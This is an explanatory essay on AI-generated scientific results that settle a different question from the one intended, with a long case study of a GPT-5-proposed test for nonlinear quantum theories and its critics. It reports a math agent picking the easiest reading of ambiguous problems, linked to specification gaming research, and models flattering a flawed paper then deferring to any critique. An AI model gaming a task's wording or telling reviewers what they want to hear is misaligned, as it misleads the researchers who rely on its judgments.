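# AI-proposed scientific ideas that answer a different question: how such errors differ from a human expert's, and how to catch them

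## What it means to answer a different question

Suppose a water company asks a chemist for a test that shows whether a sample contains living bacteria, and the chemist delivers one that detects bacterial DNA. Living bacteria always carry DNA, so the test is right for most samples, but freshly chlorinated water can contain a lot of bacterial DNA and no living bacteria.

The chemist in this invented case has done competent work. The test comes out positive on a live culture and negative on pure water, and every sentence in the note may be true, but the company still has no test for living bacteria. A mismatch is an answer like this one, which settles a different question from the one the asker wanted settled. Researchers now put open questions in physics, mathematics and the empirical sciences to language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and get back proposed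 experiments, proofs and data analyses. Some of these are plainly wrong, while others are sound and on topic but answer a different question. Human scientists make this mistake too, and statisticians were writing about it decades before language models existed.

### Four ways for an answer to fail

A mismatch is easy to confuse with other failures, which need different remedies. The simplest is a false statement. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a research agent they built at Google DeepMind. In one of their examples, a model without web access proves a claim about a knot by citing a theorem from a journal article that does not exist, and gives volume and page numbers for it. Training the model to search the web mostly stopped it from inventing papers, but it then made a subtler error, crediting a real 1976 paper with a "classical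 result" that is not in it. Readers can catch both kinds of error by looking up the reference.

An argument can also be invalid, meaning that some step does not follow from the earlier ones, even though every statement in it, including the conclusion, may be true. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), agents that reason in ordinary language are prone to such gaps, particularly when they judge their own long proofs. The way to catch this kind of error is to check each step.

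Other results are correct and well argued but already known. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from January 2026, when a model produced proofs for several problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open. One of them turned out to be an exercise from the 2012 contest that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because such a proof contains no errors, only a search of the literature will show that the result is not new.

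An answer to a different question fails to tell the asker what they wanted to know, even if all its statements are true, all its steps are valid and its result is new. People who grade AI mathematics have needed a separate label for this error. In February 2026 a group of academic mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research, and Feng and colleagues ran two versions of the AI system Aletheia on them. On the fifth problem, the experts rated one version's answer correct and the other's "Misinterpreted". On the seventh, they again rated one answer correct but labelled the other "Critically Flawed".

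Checking a proof step by step does not show whether it answers the question that was asked. The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones and ends up certain of the last line. Finding out whether that line is what the asker wanted requires comparing it with something outside the proof, so repeating the check more carefully makes the checker more certain of the last line without revealing a mismatch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, makes this point about formal proofs, which people or models write in a language that lets a program verify every step. The program checks the proof against the statement as someone encoded it. Its approval does not show that the encoding captures the informal problem, or that the result is new.

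The same holds in the laboratory. The bacteria test passes two sensible controls, a live culture and a flask of pure water. A sample full of dead bacteria would reveal the flaw, but someone would think to try it only after noticing that DNA can remain after bacteria die.

### The error of the third kind

Two well-known statistical errors are declaring an effect that is not there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He drew most of his examples from his own experience and did not deny that some of the blunders were his.

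An engineer studying corrosion brought a busy statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. He explained that his method could not register anything smaller, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which is the correct tool for a sample with its lower end cut off. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured, at successive times, what percentage of them exceeded a given diameter. The listed sizes were therefore not a sample but diameters fixed by the timing of the measurements. His data were the percentages, which needed a different method. The engineer found out only because one of his computed values fell far outside the table in the reprint, and he went back to the statistician after finding no mistake in his arithmetic.

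In another case, a geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. His neutron source also gave off some gamma radiation, about 7 per cent of the dose, so he cut the neutron doses by 7 per cent before giving the data to a statistician. The statistician fitted a line to each experiment and tested the difference between the slopes. But the mutation counts from the neutron experiment still included those caused by the stray gamma rays. The corrected analysis fitted both experiments together, with a separate term for the gamma component of the neutron experiment.

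In Kimball's next example, a researcher asked a friend by telephone how to test whether two correlations were equal. The friend recommended a standard method that assumes the correlations are independent, but these were not, because the researcher had measured three variables together and both correlations involved the same one. The mistake came out when the two men happened to attend the same seminar. Kimball's remaining example is an error of omission. A biometrician testing whether two genetic markers in a virus occur independently ignored his client's passing remark about a second, larger batch of data, in which the client had counted only some of the progeny. The test was inconclusive until the client came back and asked whether they could use both batches. Kimball concedes that the original test was a right answer to the right problem, though not the best one.

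Rechecking the statistician's calculations would not have helped in any of these cases. Kimball blamed poor communication between clients who did not describe the whole problem and consultants who did not ask. His evidence is a handful of stories, and he recognized that only the errors someone corrects become known, so nobody can say how often the others occur. His definition is narrower than that of a mismatch because it excludes wrong answers to wrong questions, whereas a mismatch can rest on good or bad reasoning.

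Statisticians have also used "third kind" for other things, but Kimball's sense spread. Schwartz and Carpenter (1999), in *The right answer for the wrong question*, applied it to public health, using homelessness, obesity and infant mortality as examples. They discussed studies that compare individuals within one population when the question was why populations or periods differ. Such a study can correctly identify which people are most likely to lose their homes without explaining why homelessness has risen. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) places the error at the start of an analysis, when the investigator chooses which quantity to estimate, and everything after that choice can be correct.

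According to the magazine Significance, the statistician George Box distinguished a big approximation, which replaces the problem one wants to solve with one that statistics can handle, from a small approximation made in solving the replacement. Checking the steps of the solution can reveal only errors in the small one. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* is harsher about the big one and accuses many statisticians of pursuing whatever alternative is mathematically tractable instead of working out what the researcher needs to ask. AI has recently drawn similar complaints.

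### The intended question and the literal question

Kimball's clients knew things about their experiments that they left out or did not explain clearly enough. The intended question is what the asker wants to know, together with everything that goes without saying in the field. The literal question is what the written words mean, taken one by one. The two rarely match completely. A writer who tried to state every convention would need words that rely on other conventions, and would still overlook many because no colleague has ever got them wrong.

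Even mathematical questions can leave things unsaid. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave Aletheia several hundred Erdős problems from a public website without the definitions that the site provides. In number theory, for instance, "convolution" can mean combining two sequences at the number *n* by running over the pairs of numbers that add up to *n* or over the pairs that multiply to *n*. Both meanings are legitimate, and the agent commonly confused readings of this kind. The people who wrote the prompt surely bear some responsibility for that.

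In other cases the question is clearly worded but is not the one intended. Erdős problem 728 asks about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a*+*b*−*n*)!. Both *a* and *b* must exceed a given fraction of *n*, and *a*+*b* must exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in machine-readable form, records that the source left out an upper limit on *a*+*b*. Without that limit, one can take *a* = *b* = *n* for any large *n*. Both products then equal *n*!·*n*!, so the first divides the second. A number theorist would probably conclude that a condition was missing, because a problem this easy would not be listed as open, but nothing in the literal question indicates the omission.

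It isn't always possible to recover what the asker meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of an AI-generated proof, reports that Erdős's meaning was unclear at the time, and that a first solution settled one version of the problem without anyone knowing whether it was the right one. When the asker is dead or was vague, others have to reconstruct the intended question, and a judgment that an answer misses it is only as reliable as that reconstruction.

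### The casual check

Most readers check scientific work casually, without first asking which question the result settles. A busy referee or colleague looks at whether the paper has the expected parts, tries a few of the steps, sees whether the cited works exist and considers whether the result is believable. This catches some errors, including invented references and the cruder gaps in an argument, but the DNA test would pass such a check.

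Experts rely on casual checks because thorough ones are slow and few people can do them. Feng and colleagues note in their account of Aletheia that only a handful of people in the world may be able to judge a solution to a given research problem in mathematics. Peer review in the field typically takes more than a year. When the team graded Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, it accepted noisier judgments in order to move faster, and most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant area.

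There is also a good reason for the habit. A person who handles the technical part of a problem well has usually spent enough time in the field to know what the problem was for, so technical skill is some evidence that the author understood the question. That inference is much less secure when the author is a language model.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they then refine it, partly by rewarding desirable outputs; for mathematics and code, they can reward answers that are verifiably correct. Newer models also write out intermediate steps,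 called a chain of thought, before answering, and may try and drop several approaches. The model has only its training and the text it has received to go on, so if the asker never wrote down the purpose of the question, the model can at best infer it.

A research agent is such a model inside software that lets it search, run code and work through many steps on its own. In Aletheia, one component generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, and the cycle repeats until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Designers separate these roles because, in Liu's judgment, self-checking reduces errors only mildly. In Rethlas, one of the agents Liu describes, the checker has no access to how the proof was produced. This should help catch bad steps, but it may help less with a misread question, because the checker works from the same wording as the generator and has no better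 information about what the asker wanted.

Feng and colleagues also report that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when a human expert would see at once that nobody meant it. They connect this with specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a task but misses its point. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, and training with rewards for reasoning raised the rate substantially. Because they chose tasks with loopholes, the result is only suggestive about scientific questions.

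If Feng and colleagues are right, a model's mismatches differ from those of an expert, who would not have considered the easy reading at all. Kimball's cases suggest otherwise. His consultants had degrees in the subject and solved the wrong problem because they were in a hurry, and psychologists have long studied how people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. It is therefore unclear whether an AI system's mismatches differ in kind from a human expert's, or only in how often they occur and how convincing they look. It is also unclear which checks find them. The errors Kimball describes were discovered through a value that fell outside a printed table, a chance meeting at a seminar, and a client who kept thinking about his experiment after the statistician had finished.

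## A test proposed by GPT-5 for nonlinear quantum theories

Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, co-wrote a 2014 paper arguing that one way of altering quantum mechanics would link distant systems instantly. He later used the paper to test how well several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, understood physics. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu recalls that GPT-5 summarized the paper perfectly and, when he questioned it further, proposed a new approach to the problem. The equations it wrote in that exchange became the core of an article that passed peer review at Physics Letters B. Hsu thinks it is the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI.

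That credit rests on Hsu's account. In the article's acknowledgements he claims less for the models, saying he used them "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". The physicist Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, adds that Hsu had already pointed GPT-5 towards the quantum state of a whole field, so its proposal was probably a small step from there. Kajuri still finds the central idea neat and says it would have impressed him coming from a graduate student.

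GPT-5 was not given a written problem, so the intended question has to be inferred from the article. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) set out to determine whether nonlinear terms can be added to quantum field theory without violating relativity. The article gives a condition that any such term must satisfy. The condition follows from the article's premises, but it detects action at a distance rather than nonlinearity. The best-known nonlinear theory satisfies it, although physicists had shown by 1990 that this theory allows faster-than-light signals.

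### Linear evolution and Weinberg's term

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state, Ψ, from which one computes the probabilities of measurement results. The Schrödinger equation gives the rate at which the state changes:

iħ dΨ/dt = HΨ

Here ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, is an operator (a rule that turns one state into another). H encodes the energies and forces in the system and does not depend on the system's state. This makes the evolution linear, meaning that any weighted sum of two states (a superposition) evolves into the same weighted sum of what each state would become on its own.

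In 1989 Steven Weinberg studied what would happen if H did depend on the state. The simplest version of his idea adds a term λ⟨O⟩O to the Hamiltonian. O is the operator for a measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is the average result of measuring O on many systems in the state Ψ, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The added term is proportional to ⟨O⟩, so it vanishes when the average is zero.

The spin of an electron shows the difference. Measuring spin along any axis gives either +1 or −1. Let X, Y and Z be the spin measurements along three perpendicular axes, and let the whole Hamiltonian be λ⟨Z⟩Z. For a spin pointing up, ⟨Z⟩ and Z both equal +1. For a spin pointing down, both equal −1, so their product is still +1. Both states therefore pick up the same overall phase, which no measurement can detect. If the evolution were linear, every superposition of up and down would also stay unchanged. But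 a spin tilted 45 degrees from the z axis has ⟨Z⟩ ≈ 0.71, and this Hamiltonian makes it turn about that axis at the rate 2λ⟨Z⟩/ħ. A spin tilted 90 degrees has ⟨Z⟩ = 0 and does not turn.

In *Does quantum mechanics have nonlinear terms*, published in Physics Today, Weinberg explained that physicists could learn by questioning quantum mechanics, though he did not think it was in immediate danger. If no generalization worked, they might better understand why the theory succeeds. If a plausible one did work, they would have to ask why the ordinary theory is so nearly right.

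### A condition from the slicing of spacetime

Relativity has no universal present. Two events are spacelike separated if not even light could travel from one to the other, and observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which happened first. To follow a field as it evolves, physicists choose a slice through spacetime to count as "now", then a later slice, and so on. The slices are usually flat, but curved ones that bulge forward in some places are just as legitimate. The predictions must not depend on the choice of slices, a requirement called foliation independence.

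Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger independently worked out how to evolve a field through arbitrary slices. In their equation one pushes the slice forward a little at a single point *x* and leaves the rest where it was:

iħ δΨ/δσ(*x*) = H(*x*)Ψ

The left side is the change in the state per unit of push at *x*. H(*x*) is the Hamiltonian density, the part of the Hamiltonian from the neighbourhood of *x*.

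GPT-5's suggestion was to start from this equation and require foliation independence of a nonlinear theory. The linear case comes first. Take two spacelike-separated points, *x* and *y*, and push the slice by a small amount ε at each. Pushing at *x* multiplies the state by 1 − (iε/ħ)H(*x*), and pushing at *y* multiplies it by 1 − (iε/ħ)H(*y*). The final slice has the same two bumps whichever came first, so the final state must be the same too. Multiplying out the two orders and subtracting leaves only one thing, apart from a factor of ε²/ħ²:

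H(*x*)H(*y*) − H(*y*)H(*x*)

This is the commutator of the two operators, written [H(*x*), H(*y*)], and it is zero when their order does not matter. Ordinary field theory meets the requirement because local operators at spacelike separation commute, a property called microcausality.

Adding a state-dependent term N(*x*) to the Hamiltonian density changes the commutator to [H(*x*) + N(*x*), H(*y*) + N(*y*)]. This adds three terms: [H(*x*), N(*y*)], [N(*x*), H(*y*)] and [N(*x*), N(*y*)].

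There is also an effect with no counterpart in a linear theory. The push at *x* changes the state, and N(*y*) depends on the state, so by the time one pushes at *y* the operator there is no longer the same. Write δN(*y*; *x*) for the change in N(*y*) per unit of push at *x*. Going to *x* first then adds −(iε²/ħ)δN(*y*; *x*)Ψ to the final state, while going to *y* first adds −(iε²/ħ)δN(*x*; *y*)Ψ. Collecting everything and dividing out the common factor gives the condition:

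[H(*x*), N(*y*)] + [N(*x*), H(*y*)] + [N(*x*), N(*y*)] + iħ(δN(*x*; *y*) − δN(*y*; *x*)) = 0

Hsu calls this the integrability condition. It must hold for every allowed state and every pair of spacelike-separated points. If it fails, two ways of slicing the same region of spacetime lead to different states.

Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear terms. In the local form of Weinberg's term, N(*x*) = λ⟨O(*x*)⟩O(*x*), both the operator and the average belong to the point *x*. Every commutator in the condition then pairs an operator at *x* with one at *y*, so all of them vanish if microcausality holds. The δN terms also vanish, because a push at *y* cannot change an average at *x* when the operators at the two points commute. Weinberg's term therefore satisfies the condition, assuming microcausality, which Hsu later questions.

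He also tried a nonlocal version, in which the number multiplying O(*x*) is a weighted sum of averages taken throughout space. A push at *y* changes the average there, which immediately changes N(*x*) through the weighted sum. The δN terms then no longer cancel, so the condition fails.

The remaining term comes from a recent attempt to build a nonlinear theory without faster-than-light effects. Kaplan and Rajendran (2022), in *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry*, describe its basic step as shifting the field operators of an ordinary field theory by a small amount proportional to the field's own average. The version Hsu tested uses only averages from the past light cone of *x*, the events from which light or something slower could have reached *x*. He concluded that this version fails too, because the past light cones of *x* and *y* overlap.

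That verdict is less secure than the other two. In Hsu's calculation, a push at *y* can change averages at earlier events that lie in the past of both points. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) built a nonlinear theory of gravity that also depends only on the past light cone. They find that its δN terms vanish, because moving the slice at *y* does not change the state at events in the past of *x*. Kaplan and Rajendran's theory passes the test if the same reasoning applies to it.

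### The verdict follows locality

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, noticed a pattern in these results. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) lists Hsu's three nonlinear Hamiltonians beside three linear ones. O and P are local operators, the integrals add up contributions from all points, and G(*x*, *y*) is a weight that is zero unless *y* lies in the past of *x*. The nonlinear Hamiltonians are marked with a prime and contain an average, in angle brackets, where a linear one would have only an operator.

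| | Local | Nonlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | H₁ = ∫ O(*x*): passes | H₂ = ∬ O(*y*)P(*x*): fails; H₃ = ∬ G(*x*, *y*)O(*y*)P(*x*): fails |
| Nonlinear | H₁′ = ∫ ⟨O(*x*)⟩O(*x*): passes | H₂′ = ∬ ⟨O(*y*)⟩P(*x*): fails; H₃′ = ∬ G(*x*, *y*)⟨O(*y*)⟩P(*x*): fails |

Whether a Hamiltonian passes the test depends on whether it is local (the columns), not on whether it is linear (the rows). In a post on his blog, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), Oppenheim grants that GPT-5's suggestion leads to "technically correct mathematics" but objects that the resulting criterion has nothing to do with the problem it is supposed to solve.

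The test correctly fails H₂, because a Hamiltonian that couples distant points directly conflicts with relativity. But such a Hamiltonian fails for a reason unrelated to whether nonlinearity is compatible with relativity. A physicist asking that question learns from the failure of H₂′ only that instantaneous action at a distance is a problem.

Kajuri accepts the pattern but thinks there is more to say about how the condition produces it. He distinguishes two kinds of nonlocality. In H₂ the operator itself is spread out, because the density at *x* contains O at every other point, including *y*, where O need not commute with P(*y*). The commutators are non-zero, and there are no δN terms because nothing depends on the state. In H₂′ the operator is at *x*, and only the number multiplying it depends on distant points. Numbers commute with everything, so the commutators vanish and the failure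 comes entirely from δN.

So the condition does contain something specific to nonlinear theories. H₂′ would pass the ordinary commutator test, because its nonlocality lies in the state-dependent coefficient, but the δN terms detect it. Kajuri considers this useful, above all for challenging theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, which avoid any obvious action at a distance. That is the most interesting use of the condition, but also the least certain, because Fedida and Kent's calculation casts doubt on it.

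One could also defend the condition by noting that Hsu describes it as necessary for compatibility with relativity. A necessary condition can be correct even if some theories that meet it are incompatible with relativity. But the condition then leaves the intended question open for H₁′, the theory for which physicists already had an answer.

### How Weinberg's term lets Alice signal to Bob

Nicolas Gisin found the problem with Weinberg's theory within months of its publication, and his best-known paper on it appeared in 1990. Joseph Polchinski analysed the problem further in 1991. Their argument depends on entanglement, which links the measurement results of separate systems, and two spins are enough to demonstrate it.

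Alice and Bob are far apart, and each holds one spin of a pair in the singlet state. If both measure along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Taken alone, Bob's spin gives +1 and −1 equally often along every axis, so all his averages are zero. Suppose that Bob's spin has the Hamiltonian λ⟨Z⟩Z and Alice's has none.

If Alice does nothing, Bob's ⟨Z⟩ is zero and so is his Hamiltonian. His spin does not evolve, and whenever he measures Y his average over many pairs is 0.

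Now let Alice measure along an axis tilted 45 degrees from z towards x. She gets +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a +1, Bob's spin points the opposite way, with ⟨X⟩ = −0.71 and ⟨Z⟩ = −0.71. After a −1, both averages are +0.71. In either case ⟨Z⟩ is no longer zero, so Bob's spin starts to turn about the z axis at the rate 2λ⟨Z⟩/ħ, and after a time *t* its Y average is

⟨Y⟩ = ⟨X⟩ sin(2λ⟨Z⟩*t*/ħ)

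where ⟨X⟩ and ⟨Z⟩ are the values just after Alice's measurement. Reversing the signs of both leaves the result unchanged. The two possible spins start on opposite sides of the axis and turn in opposite directions, so they reach the same side together. Both give ⟨Y⟩ = 0.71 sin(1.41 λ*t*/ħ), which peaks when 1.41 λ*t*/ħ equals π/2, or λ*t*/ħ = 1.11. At that moment Bob's average of Y is about 0.71, whatever result Alice got.

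Bob can detect this without hearing from her. With a hundred pairs, he would expect about 85 results of +1 if she measured and about 50 if she did not. If she tilts her axis 45 degrees the other way, his average becomes −0.71, so she can send him either of two messages by choosing a direction. The calculation does not depend on the distance between them, so they can be too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time the spins take to turn.

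Czachor and Kuna, in *Complete positivity of nonlinear evolution*, give a formula for Bob's average for any axis, and it agrees with these numbers. They derive it from Weinberg's rule for combining two systems, without assuming that Alice's measurement collapses the pair into a definite state. The formula also shows why the axis must be oblique. If Alice measures along z, Bob's spin points up or down and acquires only a phase. If she measures along x, his ⟨Z⟩ stays at zero and his spin does not rotate.

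Oppenheim's own illustration uses the z axis. If Alice finds her spin up, Bob's is down, so his ⟨Z⟩ jumps from 0 to −1 and his Hamiltonian, which was zero, becomes nonzero. This shows that a distant measurement changes Bob's Hamiltonian, though Bob could not detect the change. Oppenheim expresses the change as a commutator with the coefficient λ/2, which does not follow from his definitions. With a properly normalized average, the coefficient is −λ/√2, but his argument requires only that it be nonzero.

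Standard quantum mechanics avoids this because its evolution is linear. Whichever axis Alice chooses, she leaves Bob with an equal mixture of two opposite spins, and all such mixtures give the same statistics for any measurement he makes. Physicists represent them by the same density matrix, and mixtures that share a density matrix stay indistinguishable under linear evolution. Under Weinberg's term, each spin in the mixture turns at its own rate, so mixtures that began indistinguishable soon give different statistics. Oppenheim regards this as a deeper failure than the signalling, because the density matrix no longer contains everything needed to predict a result.

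*Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014) recounts how Polchinski reformulated Weinberg's theory to eliminate the signals. In Czachor and Kuna's account, the remedy is to let quantities on Bob's side depend only on the density matrix of Bob's own system. In the example, that density matrix gives ⟨Z⟩ = 0 whether or not Alice measures, so Bob's Hamiltonian stays at zero. But the reformulated theory seemed to allow what Polchinski called an Everett phone. If measurements never collapse the state, each possible result continues in its own branch, and experimenters in different branches could communicate.

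Gisin's result therefore does not show that every nonlinear theory must allow signals faster than light, although summaries often say it does. *Superluminal signalling and chaos in nonlinear quantum dynamics* (2024) states the theorem more carefully. If two parties can share entangled states and make ordinary quantum measurements, and if no signal travels faster than light, then evolution has to be linear. A theory can avoid this conclusion by giving up one of the assumptions. Kajuri notes that Kaplan and Rajendran do without collapse for this reason. Oppenheim thinks the argument still applies to their theory, because the evolution on each side depends on the state.

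Weinberg's original theory is a good test of the new condition because the answer was already known, and the condition gets it wrong unless one adds a further argument. The spins also show why. If Alice makes no measurement, and her spin and Bob's evolve in either order under any Hamiltonians that each act on only one spin, Alice's Hamiltonian cannot change Bob's ⟨Z⟩. Both orders therefore lead to the same state, and the condition holds, even for the singlet. The signal appears only when one compares a run in which Alice measures with a run in which she does not. The condition misses this signal because it compares only pushes of the slice, and a measurement is not one.

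### Hsu's argument that operators stop commuting

Hsu wrote that Weinberg's term passes the test if operators at spacelike separation commute, but he then argued that they stop commuting in a nonlinear theory, so he did not declare the term safe.

In a linear theory, one fixed operator carries every measurable quantity from an earlier time to a later one, whatever the state. Applying the same transformation to two operators preserves their commutation relation, so if they commute at the start, they always will. In a nonlinear theory, the transformation depends on the state, so Hsu concludes that the operators are not guaranteed to keep commuting. He also cites his 2014 paper, which found that under nonlinear evolution two distant, unentangled wave packets become entangled an instant later. He takes this as a sign that operators at the two places no longer commute.

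Kajuri objects that the argument shows only that the commutators might become non-zero, and he strongly suspects that they stay at zero for a local term like Weinberg's. One can write the later operator as a series of commutators of earlier ones, and he expects each contribution to vanish if the series contains only local operators. Oppenheim calls the step unwarranted. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the operators keep commuting and that the equation remains independent of slicing, even though the theory permits faster-than-light signals.

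Hsu evidently wanted a test that would rule out theories like Weinberg's. If "compatible with relativity" meant only that the evolution does not depend on slicing, he could have reported that Weinberg's term passes and stopped there. Instead, he turned to microcausality for a reason to exclude it, and he cited Gisin and Polchinski as having reached the same conclusion in a simpler setting.

Even if his extra argument is right, the condition still does not work as that test. The argument uses only the fact that the evolution depends on the state, so it would count against every nonlinear term, local or not, without anyone computing δN. If the argument is wrong, Weinberg's term satisfies the condition and still lets Alice signal to Bob.

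## How the physics paper passed its checks, and what its critics dispute

At least five language models, Hsu himself and a journal referee had examined Hsu's condition before anyone objected that it tests the wrong property. Oppenheim also missed the problem when he first read the paper. These readers checked different things, and much of what they checked was correct.

### Models checking models

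On his podcast, Hsu says he has one instance of a model answer a research question, then passes the answer to another instance or to another company's model. The prompt tells the second model to act as a world-class theoretical physicist looking for errors, and continues: "Review each equation and each reasoning step, identify all problems and summarize your findings." A model then revises the answer, and the cycle repeats. Hsu worked mainly with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max. He added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the last rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

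Hsu treats continued disagreement among the models as a strong sign that an idea is wrong, and agreement as a somewhat weaker sign that it is right. This helped him at least once, when the models suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which derives the properties of fields from a short list of assumptions. Some verifiers accepted the suggestion, others rejected it, and further rounds did not resolve the disagreement. Hsu had to study the subject to see that the idea was mostly wrong, because a state-dependent term probably violates the theorems' assumptions.

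The verifiers had little reason to object to the condition, because their task was to check equations and steps, and the condition does follow from foliation independence. Models from different companies may catch each other's slips, but here they all had the same task. To find out what the condition detects, a verifier would have had to try it on a Hamiltonian that is linear and nonlocal, and the paper contains no such example.

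The models may also have converged on a mistake. When Hsu asked them to apply the condition to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, Gemini and Qwen-Max at first got what he considers the wrong answer. After several more cycles they agreed with GPT-5 that the theory fails, and Hsu checked the calculation himself. Fedida and Kent's later work calls that conclusion into question. If their reasoning carries over to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, neither the models nor Hsu caught the error.

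Hsu also asked the models several times whether anyone had already published such conditions, since GPT-5 might have been repeating something from its training data. They found no earlier version. But a search for an earlier copy of an equation can easily miss a paper that challenges the method behind it.

### Hsu, the referee and Oppenheim's first reading

In the article, Hsu says he checked all of the content and takes full responsibility for it. The article derives the condition in two ways, once from the general equation and once by pushing the slice forward at two points in both orders. The results match, which is good evidence that the algebra is right. But both derivations start by requiring foliation independence, so they cannot show whether that was the right requirement.

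Hsu tested the condition on Weinberg's theory, for which the answer was already known, so the test could have exposed the mismatch. When the theory passed, he kept the condition and argued that microcausality breaks down.

Hsu recalls that the journal's referee asked him to apply the new equations to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory as well. The request was sensible and led to the paper's most interesting claim, but the referee assumed that the condition was suitable. When the theory failed, the condition seemed to have detected its nonlinearity. However, the theory's nonlinear term also depends on averages from other places and times. Testing a linear term with the same kind of nonlocality would have been more revealing.

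Even a hostile reader might have approved the paper. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit (2025) fears that papers like it will overwhelm the field, but he concedes that it is "not obviously nonsense" and that an expert has to look closely to find the flaws. The critics also disagree on where it appeared. Oppenheim cites volume 862 of Physics Letters B (2025), while Diósi cites volume 872 (2026) with the same article number. Diósi's citation is probably correct, since Oppenheim wrote very soon after the journal accepted the paper.

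Oppenheim knew Gisin's work well and disliked the paper from the start. He first complained, in his post on the blog superposer, that it answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier. He had "no reason to doubt the actual math" and thought the paper was just unnecessary, which assumed that it answered Gisin's question. On 7 December 2025 he updated the post to say that the AI had reinvented the wheel and also pointed it in the wrong direction. His manuscript comparing the linear and nonlinear Hamiltonians is dated two days later.

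### Three models asked to review the paper

Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. None identified the flaw until he prompted them explicitly. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did better, noting without being told that the paper contributed nothing new, which was also Oppenheim's first verdict. After he explained the flaw, it replied that his analysis had "landed on the crux of the issue".

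That late agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 understood the objection. Oppenheim saw something similar with a paper in Nature claiming that classical gravity can produce entanglement. He reports that a model will probably praise the paper, and will fail to find the mistakes even when told that there are at least two significant ones. It agrees that the paper is fatally flawed as soon as it is given his group's critique. Testing whether a model can recognize a sound objection would also require giving it an unsound one, which Oppenheim does not report trying.

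His trial was informal. He does not say how often he ran each model, and he did not test them on a comparable sound paper to see whether they would find fault with that too. The results show only how three models behaved in December 2025, and no repeat with 2026 models has come to light. Oppenheim also used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his own manuscript and simulate peer review of it, but the incorrect coefficient in his commutator was still there afterwards.

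### Diósi's defence of the condition

Lajos Diósi, a physicist at the Wigner Research Center in Budapest, disagrees with both Hsu and Oppenheim. In his February 2026 comment, he accepts foliation independence as the right test of covariance, the requirement that a theory's laws and predictions be the same for all observers. But he argues that a local nonlinear term like Weinberg's passes the test. If he is right, Hsu's central claim that state-dependent evolution violates covariance is false.

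The disagreement is about whether operators at spacelike separation keep commuting. Diósi begins with one particular initial state and solves the nonlinear equation for it. The solution gives the average ⟨O⟩ at every place and time as an ordinary number. With those numbers put into the Hamiltonian, it becomes an ordinary Hamiltonian that varies in time, and the evolution operator U that it generates is unitary. This means that another operator, U†, exactly reverses it, so UU† = 1. An operator A turns into U†AU at a later time and B turns into U†BU. Their commutator is then

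(U†AU)(U†BU) − (U†BU)(U†AU) = U†(AB − BA)U

because the UU† in the middle of each product cancels. If A and B commute at the start, the right-hand side is zero and they commute at all later times. A different initial state gives a different U, but the cancellation works in the same way. Hsu was right that no single U works for every state, but the proof does not need one.

Diósi also finds an inconsistency in how Hsu set up the evolution. Physicists can apply the evolution to the state, to the operators, or partly to each. Hsu applied the full evolution to both. Diósi shows that even in ordinary linear theory, this would keep every average at its initial value.

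Diósi (2026) returned to the subject in September with *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*. He says his disagreement with Hsu prompted the work. He extends the argument to any Hamiltonian that depends on the state through averages at the present moment. In one example, a spin turns about the z axis at a rate proportional to its own average ⟨X⟩. He solves the equations exactly and finds that the three spin operators keep their usual commutation relations. Diósi's argument proves Kajuri's suspicion that local terms preserve microcausality.

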